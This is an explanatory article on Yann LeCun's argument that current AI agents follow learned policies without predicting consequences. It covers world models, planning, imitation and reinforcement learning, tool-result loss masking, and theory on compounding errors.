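# The argument that AI agents follow learned recipes without predicting consequences, and what planning with world models would change

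## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. A robot clearing a table is an agent. So is a language-model agent, which is a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, running in a loop with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. To build the part that chooses actions, engineers can either train a network that turns an observation directly into an action, or give the agent a model that predicts the result of each possible action and have it search for the action with the best predicted result.

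Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, argues that nearly all current AI agents choose actions without predicting their consequences. He thinks this makes them unreliable in unfamiliar situations and expensive to train, and he wants agents that plan with a learned model of the world instead. Other researchers dispute parts of his argument, including the premise that current agents don't predict consequences.

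### Policies, world models and planning

*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), Meta AI's outline of LeCun's ideas from his years at the company, describes a teenager who has just learned to drive and has never practised on snow. On a snowy road, the teenager expects that taking the next bend at the usual speed would end in a skid, and slows down.

The state is the description of the situation that the agent works from, here the road surface, the car's speed and the distance to the bend. A policy is the learned rule that maps the agent's observations and goal to an action. Developers mostly train policies by having them copy recorded actions (imitation learning) or by letting them try actions and making the rewarded ones more likely (reinforcement learning). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the position paper that laid out his full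 proposal, LeCun writes the policy as a function A that gives the action a = A(s), where s is the state.

A world model takes a state and a possible action and returns the next state: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). Given "snow, full speed, turn the wheel", a good one returns a car sliding off the road. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun distinguishes such models from those that only forecast how the world will evolve by itself. A traffic forecast that leaves out the driver's own actions may be useful, but the driver can't use it to compare braking with coasting. A world model doesn't have to predict everything. The driver needs to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the leaves on the trees, so LeCun's preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead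 of its pixels.

Planning is the search for actions whose predicted outcomes best meet an objective. The planner scores each predicted state s with a number C(s), called the cost, where lower is better. It takes a candidate sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T−1] and applies the world model repeatedly to get a chain of predicted states s[1], …, s[T], called a rollout. Then it adds up C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]) and looks for the sequence with the lowest total. The number of steps, T, is the horizon. If leaving the lane has a high cost and arriving late has a low one, "brake early, then steer" gets a lower total than "steer at full speed", even if nobody demonstrated it to the agent. Many planners carry out only the first part of the best sequence, observe what happened and plan again, which control engineers call model-predictive control.

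Agents with an explicit world model are model-based, and agents without one are model-free. The terms can confuse, because "model" here means the world model and has nothing to do with the "model" in "large language model". An agent built around an LLM counts as model-free if the network simply outputs the next action. In plain words, such an agent follows a learned recipe: it uses a policy without computing and comparing the outcomes of alternatives. (The heading "The Recipe for Disaster", under which Duke University's *The Agentic Surge* (2026) summarises LeCun's warnings about agents, is only the idiom.)

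### The four claims

LeCun gave a compact version of the argument in a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026. On his slides, *World Models* (2026), he divides agents into "System 1", which maps a state to an action, and "System 2", which plans with a world model. The labels come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast, automatic thought and slow, deliberate thought. Taken together with the interview and the 2022 paper, the lecture contains four claims:

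1. Present agents map situations to actions without predicting what the actions will bring about.
2. They therefore fail in new situations.
3. They therefore need enormous numbers of examples.
4. Planning with a learned world model would remedy both faults.

LeCun has stated the claim about prediction more strongly in some places than in others. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports him saying that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. On his slide, he put it more strongly, writing that System 1 agents have "no way to imagine the effect of actions" and that LLM-based agents are System 1 agents. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called LLMs "completely incapable" of predicting consequences. He was more careful with Manyika, speaking of a "pure LLM" and granting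 that some systems generate many candidate sequences and have a separate network rate them and pick the best. He no longer counts these systems as pure LLMs, and he regards what they do as a very primitive form of search.

The careful version of the argument is easier to defend but covers less. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as the language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that writes prompts, calls tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing. The harness may supply some of what the model alone lacks, so applying a point about the model to the whole agent requires further evidence.

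LeCun argues that systems that don't predict consequences will fail in new situations. He told Manyika that developers must train an LLM for every situation it may meet, but a long tail of rare questions always remains outside the training set, and on those a system that had looked amazingly smart suddenly looks stupid. Mistakes matter more with agents because agents act on them. According to Duke University, a small error that would be a typo in a conversation could be a deleted database in an agent's workflow.

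This inference has a gap, because a world model also learns only from its training data. LeCun wrote in the 2022 paper that the model's quality would depend greatly on the diversity of the state sequences it is trained on. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that knowledge of consequences carries over to new situations better than knowledge of what to do. This premise has some intuitive support. Snow is slippery for every car and every destination, whereas the right steering angle changes with the car and the road. Gamble argues similarly that a policy that works on one robot arm typically needs significant adaptation to work on another, while objects fall the same way whichever arm drops them. But the premise is empirical, and a network could learn physics just as patchily as it learns actions.

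The claim about examples starts by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours. The best autonomous driving systems of 2022, according to Meta AI, needed millions or billions of pieces of labelled data and millions of reinforcement-learning trials in virtual environments, and still drove less reliably than people. LeCun's explanation is that an agent without a world model can find out how to improve an action only by trying variations of it in the world, and that each trial returns a single number, the reward, which carries little information. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down for a turn, most of which a person can skip by foreseeing the skid.

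This claim is about practice at a particular task, not about data in general. LeCun calculates on his slides that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and, with 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte per second, has taken in 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. That is slightly more than the 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of text in a typical LLM's training set. The teenager's 20 hours come after some 17 years of watching the world. A world model can therefore learn from a million hours of unlabelled video, as V-JEPA 2 on the same slides did, without contradicting the claim. A planning agent that still needed huge numbers of demonstrations or trials for each new task would count against LeCun.

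The proposed remedy is an agent that searches for a solution to each new task on the spot, so it can do the task zero-shot, meaning without training examples of it. LeCun advises other researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. He would keep reinforcement learning only for when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic, which estimates future costs. He also expects planning agents to be safer, since designers can add guardrail objectives, costs that rule out unsafe predicted outcomes. He went further when he told Gamble that predicting consequences is "the only way" to build a reliable agent. That is much harder to show than that planning helps, because it would take evidence that agents without planning cannot become as reliable in another way, such as through broader training.

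LeCun was more tentative in the 2022 paper. He wrote that the search for good action sequences "may be very difficult in practice", and he left open how an agent should learn to break a complex task into subgoals. He also asked whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA, a stack of predictors working at different time scales, and train it from video. In October 2026 the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported the first complete and reproducible implementation of the hierarchical design in *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事*.

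LeCun also makes an exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that language models work well in both because reasoning there consists more or less of manipulating symbols. This is a large exception, since coding agents are language-model agents too. The *Daedalus* interview suggests that code may also be a special case because a system can run a program and check the result. An agent that can easily try an action and undo it has less need to predict the action's effect.

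### Three things that "prediction" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether agents predict comes from running together three cases, which the snowy bend can separate.

A driver who has memorised a response for each kind of bend, and nothing else, would steer the same way in snow as on a dry road unless some memorised case included snow. This driver makes no predictions at all, and LeCun's phrase "no way to imagine the effect of actions" suggests that AI agents work the same way.

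An experienced winter driver also acts without deliberating. They slow down before an icy bend while talking to a passenger, without considering what would happen if they didn't. Yet they adjust for grip, speed and load much as they would if they had calculated the skid, because years of experiencing the consequences have shaped the reflex. An AI agent can likewise have an implicit world model, which is predictive information inside a policy that nobody built to output predictions. Researchers have to look for this model inside the network, or change the consequences of actions and see whether the behaviour adapts, because watching the agent choose will not reveal it.

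An agent can also explicitly predict the results of alternative actions. The driver pictures braking now, coasting and turning back, then picks the best option. This is planning in LeCun's sense, and it requires both a prediction for each option and a comparison among them. A language-model agent that writes "deleting this folder will break the build" before it acts has made an explicit prediction in words, but it may have considered only one action. LeCun discounts this kind of written-out reasoning, which he described to Gamble as a very inefficient way of coercing a next-word predictor into something close to reasoning.

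LeCun's own architecture can blur the distinction between a policy and a planner. In the 2022 paper, an agent has two modes, one reactive and one that plans. Planning takes a lot of computation because the agent must run its world model many times for a single decision. LeCun therefore proposed training a policy on the planner's output, adjusting the policy's action, A(s[t]), to match the best action found by planning as closely as possible. He calls the resulting skill "compiled". A compiled policy needs only one pass through a network and makes no predictions when it acts, so it is a learned recipe by the definition above, though its choices still reflect the planner's earlier predictions. The paper also lets the policy propose an initial plan for the planner to improve. The two-way division on the Brown slides omits these interactions between the modes.

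These distinctions affect what evidence can prove. If researchers found a detailed world model inside an agent that wasn't trained to predict, that would refute the claim that the agent has no predictive knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to compare actions. Failure in a new situation doesn't prove that an agent makes no predictions, since an agent with a poor implicit world model would also fail.

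### Where the idea comes from

LeCun wrote in 2022 that others had already formulated almost all of his paper's ideas. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets a person try out alternatives before acting (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). In 1948 Edward Tolman reviewed experiments in which rats first wandered through a maze without reward. Once food was placed in the maze, they quickly ran it about as well as rats that had found food there all along. He concluded that they had learned something like a map and not just a chain of turns. Engineers developed planning separately. The Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure, which LeCun dates to 1962, improves a whole sequence of control inputs using known equations of how the system moves, so the equations serve as the world model. In Richard Sutton's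 Dyna architecture of 1991, an agent learns its model from experience and then practises on imagined steps as well as real ones. In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict simple video games and, for one of the games, trained the policy entirely inside the network's predictions. That policy then chose actions directly, without searching over alternatives.

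### Who disagrees, and LeCun's stake in the answer

Researchers disagree about whether present agents lack a world model. The textbook by Van Duijn and colleagues has separate sections on the evidence for and against world models in LLMs. Some people also dispute, at least by implication, that agents will fail in new situations if they don't predict consequences. LeCun says that many people in AI think the field already has the right paradigm and only needs to scale it up, and anyone who thinks so expects wider training to cover the situations that now cause trouble.

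Some researchers who question world models as a remedy also see flaws in current AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds LLMs error-prone on spatial and physical problems. But 蒋 reports that she considers it unclear what a world model should model, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the general intelligence its supporters hope for. She also complains that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thinks AI systems with their own world models are realistic, but says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that "we don't yet know how" to build them. Another researcher in the same article says that reasoning and planning become completely intractable with simple, uniform world models. LeCun acknowledges a similar problem, reminding Manyika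 that the pioneers of the 1950s hoped to solve any problem by search and then found that most interesting search problems are intractable.

LeCun has a commercial interest in the outcome. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris company that develops world models. Fortune (2026) reported that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The company was then less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The Brown slides are partly a pitch for the company. The slide that contrasts the two kinds of agent presents planning as the way AMI Labs'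 systems work, and a later slide says the company aims to become the main provider of intelligent systems. Gamble's interview describes AMI Labs as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta.

None of this makes the argument wrong. LeCun published it in 2022, well before AMI Labs existed, and the firms that sell language-model agents have an equally strong interest in rejecting it. But AMI Labs has no product that could test the argument, so for now the evidence on planning has to come from published research systems. In September 2026 the company's vice-president for world models said it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

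## How agents are trained to choose actions

LeCun's first claim, that present agents act without predicting consequences, is partly about their training. Developers have published enough training recipes to check the claim, and the recipes partly support it. The methods that turn a network into an agent grade its actions without requiring it to predict their results. But a language model has usually been trained extensively to predict before that stage.

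### One cycle of an agent

A language-model agent reads and writes text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, the agent's permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of text) and outputs new tokens one after another. In this example, the new tokens form a short piece of reasoning and a tool call, `cat README.md`, which displays the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call.

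The history h[t] holds the instructions and all earlier actions and results. The policy π gives a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples an action a[t] ~ π(a | h[t]). The computer carries it out and returns an observation o[t], and the next history is h[t+1] = (h[t], a[t], o[t]). The agent gets o[t] by running the command, so the cycle doesn't require predicting it. Codex has a tool for updating its "plan", but only in the everyday sense of a list of intended steps.

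A vision-language-action model, the robot counterpart, goes through a similar cycle. The network receives the current camera images, usually the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink". It outputs a short block of movements, for example 50 target positions for the arm that together take one second. The robot carries out some or all of the block, the cameras take new images, and the network outputs the next block. The system acts for a short stretch and then observes again, as in model-predictive control, but the block contains only commands. The network doesn't output a predicted image or the mug's future position, and the system doesn't score alternative blocks against each other.

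### Learning from recorded actions

In imitation learning, developers adjust the network's weights θ to make the recorded actions more probable, by minimising the average negative log-probability:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a[t] | h[t])

The sum runs over the N recorded actions, or over their tokens if the actions are text. An action the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. For robot movements, which are continuous numbers, developers often use the squared distance between the recorded movement and the network's output. This amounts to the same loss if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

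The loss formula does not include the outcome of an action. Suppose a recorded programmer typed `git stash`, which sets unsaved work aside. A policy might put some of its probability on `git stash push`, which does the same thing, or the same amount on `git reset --hard`, which destroys the work. The loss is equally high in both cases because it depends only on the probability the policy gave to `git stash`.

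Consequences also affect training through the developers' choice of which recordings to use. For *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a family of coding models, the developers had an existing agent attempt tasks from real software projects. About 18,500 of the attempts passed all the projects' tests and 55,500 did not, and only the passing ones were used in the final imitation stage. Alibaba likewise threw out failed attempts when training its coding model, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), and used a second agent to run proposed code and check for errors. A policy trained on such data copies actions that turned out well, but it doesn't need to represent why they did.

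Robot developers rely on imitation more than language model developers do. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that they are still trying to scale up imitation with far less data than language models had from the internet, and that the main remaining problem is getting reinforcement learning to work on robots. He expects the solution to be practice in conventional physics simulators. Such a simulator could serve as a world model during training, but the finished policy would act without it.

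### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the basic policy-gradient update after the agent's attempt at a task is

θ ← θ + α · A · Σ ∇ log π(a[t] | h[t])

where α is a small step size, ∇ log π(a[t] | h[t]) is the change in the weights that would most increase the log-probability of the action taken, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. With A fixed at 1 and recorded actions in place of the agent's own, this would be a step of imitation learning. In effect the agent imitates itself, towards its better attempts and away from its worse ones. (Papers on reinforcement learning call these attempts "rollouts", but they are real actions with real results, unlike the imagined rollouts of a planner.)

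A common way to compute A is to let the agent try the same task several times and compare the rewards. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the formula A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four attempts succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets A = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In the basic version, every action in an attempt shares the same A, so unnecessary actions in a successful attempt also become more likely.

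Other methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward and measure the advantage against that estimate. The estimate is a prediction, but only of a single number, and the finished policy can act without it.

Consequences enter training through the reward, which can account for many of them. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), agents use office tools in a simulated company. The reward is normally the share c of the task's requirements that the agent met, minus a term for forbidden content. If the agent also caused an unrequested side effect, the reward drops to 0.25c − 0.25. An agent that meets every requirement but deletes an unrelated file scores 0 instead of 1, and one that meets half the requirements and deletes the file scores −0.125.

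Reinforcement learning discourages an agent from deleting files. But the checker finds a deletion only after it has happened, and the update then makes the actions that led to it less likely. The agent never has to output a predicted next state. The method compares finished attempts during training, whereas a planner compares predicted outcomes before it acts.

Vedder argues that this kind of training nevertheless teaches cause and effect. He writes that nothing forces a model that only imitates to learn what causes what, because it is a passive observer, whereas a model scored on results does badly if it acts on false beliefs. He credits reinforcement learning with removing most of language models' confusions about cause and effect, and says that it now takes up most of their training compute. If he is right, today's agents are more like the experienced winter driver, whose reflexes were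 shaped by many past consequences, than the driver who has memorised the bends. But his argument doesn't show that agents work out consequences when they act.

### Tool results in training

The formulas above leave out pretraining, which makes up most of a language model's history. Before anyone trains it as an agent, the model learns to predict each next token of an enormous body of text. This text includes error logs, program output, tutorials that show a command followed by its result, and stories about what people do and what happens to them. To predict such text well, the model has to learn something about the consequences of actions and events.

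Some developers now add more material of this kind in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and agent training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a 500-billion-token midtraining run for an Nvidia model. About 6 billion of those tokens were system logs and output from automatic software builds. The researchers added them because their records of code changes didn't show how the environment responded.

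They also used documents that give a file's original contents, the sequence of edits programmers made to it, and its final contents. Learning to predict the final contents from the first two parts amounts to learning a world model. When asked for a file's exact contents after a series of edits, a model trained without edit histories succeeded in 1.3% of cases, while one trained for equally long on a mixture that was half edit histories succeeded in 29.8%. This world model covers very little, though, since applying edits takes careful bookkeeping but doesn't require knowing whether the program will still run.

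Agent training then mostly stops asking for predictions about the environment. The recording of an agent's work alternates between its own output and tool results, and developers can decide token by token what counts towards the loss. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write this with a mask m[t] that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest:

L(θ) = −Σ m[t] log p(x[t] | x[1], …, x[t−1]) / Σ m[t]

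Setting m[t] = 0 for a tool result leaves it in the prompt, so the model still learns to respond to it, but the loss doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict it. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training with long contexts, describes masking all tool results as standard in agent fine-tuning. It notes that the masked results then influence the weights only indirectly, through later tokens that are included in the loss.

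*Motif 3* (2026) and *NeoHorse-1* (2026) both describe masking the loss during the imitation stage so that only tokens the assistant produces count. *ReToolSQL* (2026) applies the same mask when training a database-querying agent with reinforcement learning. Its developers argue that an unmasked loss would reward the policy for memorising database contents and would distort the policy gradient with tokens that the model never chose.

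Masking varies more in midtraining. *daVinci-Dev* used no mask at that stage and masked user and tool tokens only in the imitation stage that followed, while Singhal and colleagues masked tool results in both stages. All these reports come from developers who publish their methods in detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about how they train their agents, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest agents.

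Masking can make a model worse at prediction than it was before training. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. The models trained only on actions were worse than the original models at predicting most of the output text in 300 other sessions.

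The researchers also compared the weight changes that would improve acting with those that would improve prediction. At the start these pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions). After 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity was indistinguishable from noise, so learning to act was no longer improving prediction. This is evidence against the idea that practice at acting automatically keeps predictions accurate. It doesn't prove that the model lost its knowledge of commands, because a model that assigns worse probabilities to terminal text may still hold that knowledge in another form.

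One might expect agents to improve if developers simply removed the mask. The results conflict:

- Singhal and colleagues midtrained the same model with and without tool results in the loss and then gave both versions identical imitation training. The masked version solved 37.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the unmasked version 27.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is far larger than the one or two points they attribute to chance.
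- In a small test for *Youtu-LLM* (2025), masking made only a marginal difference, and the developers chose to mask for consistency with their other experiments.
- Zhang, Makhija and colleagues removed the mask in the imitation stage and found a benefit only after reinforcement learning. It was clear for the smaller model and mixed for the larger one, which solved fewer tasks on the first try but more when it had 16 tries.

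The Nvidia result counts against the view that a lack of prediction holds agents back, because more practice at prediction made the agent worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that long, noisy file dumps and test logs used up capacity that the model needed for its own actions. LeCun can reply with his case for JEPA, which is that a model shouldn't have to predict every detail of what comes next. But the experiment didn't test a model that predicts summaries, so it doesn't show whether that would have helped.

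### What written reasoning adds

Most current language-model agents write some reasoning before they act. The policy first generates a text z from the history h, then chooses an action a given both, a ~ π(a | h, z). This gives the network more computation before it chooses an action, and it lets intermediate conclusions influence the choice. The text can also contain predictions, such as "if I rename this function, the tests will fail".

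In imitation learning, the loss usually includes the recorded reasoning, so the model learns to write similar text. In reinforcement learning, the advantage calculated for the whole attempt also applies to the reasoning. Vedder stresses that nobody needs to read or correct the reasoning, because styles that lead to good results become more common. He says that this lets models carry out multi-step search in text. An agent could learn in this way to write out several options, predict the result of each and pick the best. That would be planning in LeCun's sense, even though the developers had not built a planner.

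The same training doesn't ensure that the predictions are accurate. If the agent writes a false prediction and then happens to take the right action, a reward for the final result reinforces both. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found a related failure when they used imitation and reinforcement learning to train a 2-billion-parameter model to write down, before each action, what it expected to happen. Its forecasts looked plausible but were often wrong or misleading. They concluded that late training can bring out an ability a model already has but is poor at creating one, and they moved the forecasting practice into midtraining. Their model was very small, and a larger one might have had more forecasting ability to bring out.

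An agent's written forecast, even if accurate, is part of planning only if the agent compared it with forecasts for other actions. To tell whether the agent was planning, we would also need to know whether a different forecast would have changed its choice, which may not be clear from the text alone.

### A blocked corridor

A small example shows how a policy differs from a planner. A robot at junction J can reach its goal through a left corridor in 4 steps or a right corridor in 6. Developers trained a policy on 100 recorded trips, 99 of which went left. The policy receives only the robot's location, and its imitation loss is lowest when it chooses left at J with probability 0.99.

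Now someone locks a door at the entrance to the left corridor. The robot tries to go left, bumps into the door and is still at J. Its input hasn't changed, so its probabilities haven't either. On average, it will bump into the door 99 times before it chooses to go right, and will reach the goal after 99 + 6 = 105 steps. If the robot always takes the most probable action, it will never reach the goal.

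Retraining fixes this, but slowly at first. Suppose the robot practises in groups of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 6 steps and 0 otherwise. Only an attempt that moves right on its first step can succeed. The chance that all 16 go left is 0.99^16, or 85%. In such a group every reward is 0, so no attempt is better than average and the policy doesn't change. On average, it takes about seven groups, or more than 100 attempts, to get a group with a success to learn from.

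A planner for the same robot has a world model with entries such as Pred(J, left) = L1, where L1 is the first position in the left corridor. Its search gives 4 steps for the left route and 6 for the right, so the robot also tries the left first and bumps into the door. The model predicted L1, but the robot observes that it is still at J. The planner corrects this one entry to Pred(J, left) = J and searches again. The right route still takes 6 steps, while trying left first would take at least 7. The robot turns right and arrives after 7 steps in total, or 6 on later trips, without new demonstrations or rewards.

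The example favours the planner. Its model was already correct about the corridor on the right, and the model was a table, so one entry could change without affecting the others. A neural network that predicts from camera images has no such entry to edit. The planner can also fall into a habit. If someone unlocks the door, it will keep taking the longer route because its model still predicts that the left route is blocked.

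The policy had unusually poor information. If it received a camera image of the door, or a history that included the failed attempt, it could turn after the first bump without any change to its weights. A language-model agent has such a history because the harness appends every error message to the prompt. Whether the agent then responds sensibly depends on how well its training carries over to an obstacle it hasn't met.

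## Why new situations are hard for a learned policy

LeCun's second claim is that agents that don't predict consequences fail in new situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those in its training data. A change in the world can cause it, such as someone locking a door in a corridor. The agent can also cause it, because one small mistake may put it in a state that no demonstrator visited. The best-known theoretical result about imitation learning is about shifts that the agent causes.

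### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a policy learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car near the verge. If the policy lets the car drift towards the verge, it has had little training for that situation and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, in states that the expert visits. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, one wrong action ruins every step after it. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and it then costs 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds these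 up:

expected extra cost = Σ ε(1−ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ εT²

The expected number of steps ruined by a mistake grows with the square of T because a longer task has more steps where the first mistake can happen and more steps left after it. With ε = 0.01, that number is 0.53 for a task of 10 steps and 1.97 for one of 20, nearly four times as much. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound on the policy's shortfall proportional to T² divided by the number of demonstrations, so by that bound imitation may need four times as many demonstrations for a task twice as long.

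With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 100 lost steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the agent would lose about εT = 1 step. The bound is pessimistic, since an agent can't lose more than 100 steps out of 100, and one that never recovers from its first mistake loses about 37 on average. But the loss does grow quadratically for some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples.

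The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy act, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain and repeat. The driving policy now gets examples of how to come back from the verge, because it has been there. If J is the total cost of a task, the guarantee is

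J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate any available policy can reach on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within about three steps, u is about 3 and the total cost of the 100-step task rises by about 3, plus the constant. If a wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u is as large as the number of steps left and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, being able to consult the expert during training gives no improvement over plain imitation.

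DAgger reduces compounding errors without a world model, by changing which states the training data cover. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because the agent practises in states it reaches itself. So the quadratic bound is an argument against training on recorded demonstrations alone. It is a weaker argument against today's language-model agents, which go through a good deal of reinforcement learning, than against robots, which mostly don't.

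Robots have a further disadvantage because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple policy, one whose movements vary smoothly with what it observes, can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task if it learns only from demonstrations. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves, which should make imitation easy. For discrete actions such as chess moves or words, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper cites *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) as showing that training with the log-probability loss can stop errors from growing with task length in some discrete settings.

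The proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, the rule by which actions change the state. Two different systems can fit the demonstrations, and the behaviour that keeps one steady makes the other unstable. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. This result supports LeCun more directly than the quadratic bound does, because a world model is supposed to contain the dynamics that the learner lacks. However, a world model trained on the same demonstrations couldn't distinguish the two systems either. It would also need data on what happens when actions differ from the expert's.

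Other remedies take less effort. In a simulation of one of their hard cases, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain imitation went badly off course. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better, and executing actions in blocks of four or eight did better still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that developers can disturb the expert's actions with random noise while recording. The demonstrations then include recoveries, and developers don't have to keep going back to the expert as they do with DAgger.

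### The argument from token errors

LeCun has also made a simpler argument about LLMs, in a social media thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. If each generated token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. For e = 0.01, this is about 0.37 when n = 100 and about 0.00004 when n = 1,000. Training can reduce e but not to zero, so LeCun concluded that LLMs would have to stop being autoregressive (generating each token from the ones before it). In September 2025 he was still calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed", according to PPC Land.

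The formula assumes that errors are independent and that none can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether the assumptions hold for real systems that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output.

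*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that a single error rate e can't describe every token. Most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, and only a few key tokens determine whether the answer is right. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 10 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, while the other 990 have an error rate of 0.001%. The answer is then correct about 90% of the time.

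Agents can also correct themselves. A coding agent that introduces a bug may run the tests, read the failure and fix the code. If it fixes nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

But errors that aren't independent can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model in which mistakes left in the prompt raise the chance of later ones. The failure rate at step t is about q(1+c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean prompt and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the rate reaches 7% by step 100. These values are illustrative, as the paper doesn't estimate c from data. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe a related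 weakness in which LLMs reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same error in their own output. An agent may therefore gain much less from rereading its work than from running a test.

The formula would also apply to planning with a world model. LeCun's slides describe a planner's world model as autoregressive too, computing each predicted state from the last. If small errors ruined every such chain, they would ruin long rollouts as well. A planner avoids this by observing the real state and planning again, and a language-model agent does something similar each time it reads a tool result.

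### Changes of goal, surroundings and dynamics

Suppose a robot that has learned to load a dishwasher must now empty it. Only the goal has changed, so a planner can keep its world model, replace its objective and search again, provided that the model covers the states along the way. A policy trained only to load has no other way to choose its actions. A world model helps most with this kind of change, but language-model agents also handle it fairly well, because they take the goal as an instruction in words and have trained on a huge variety of instructions.

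When a robot moves to a new kitchen, the physics stays the same even though the surroundings change. A world model helps if it has learned how drawers and cups behave in general, but it will be wrong about the new kitchen if it has learned only the old one. A policy also needs to have learned patterns that hold across kitchens. For example, a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes gave good directions, but they got worse when researchers closed some streets.

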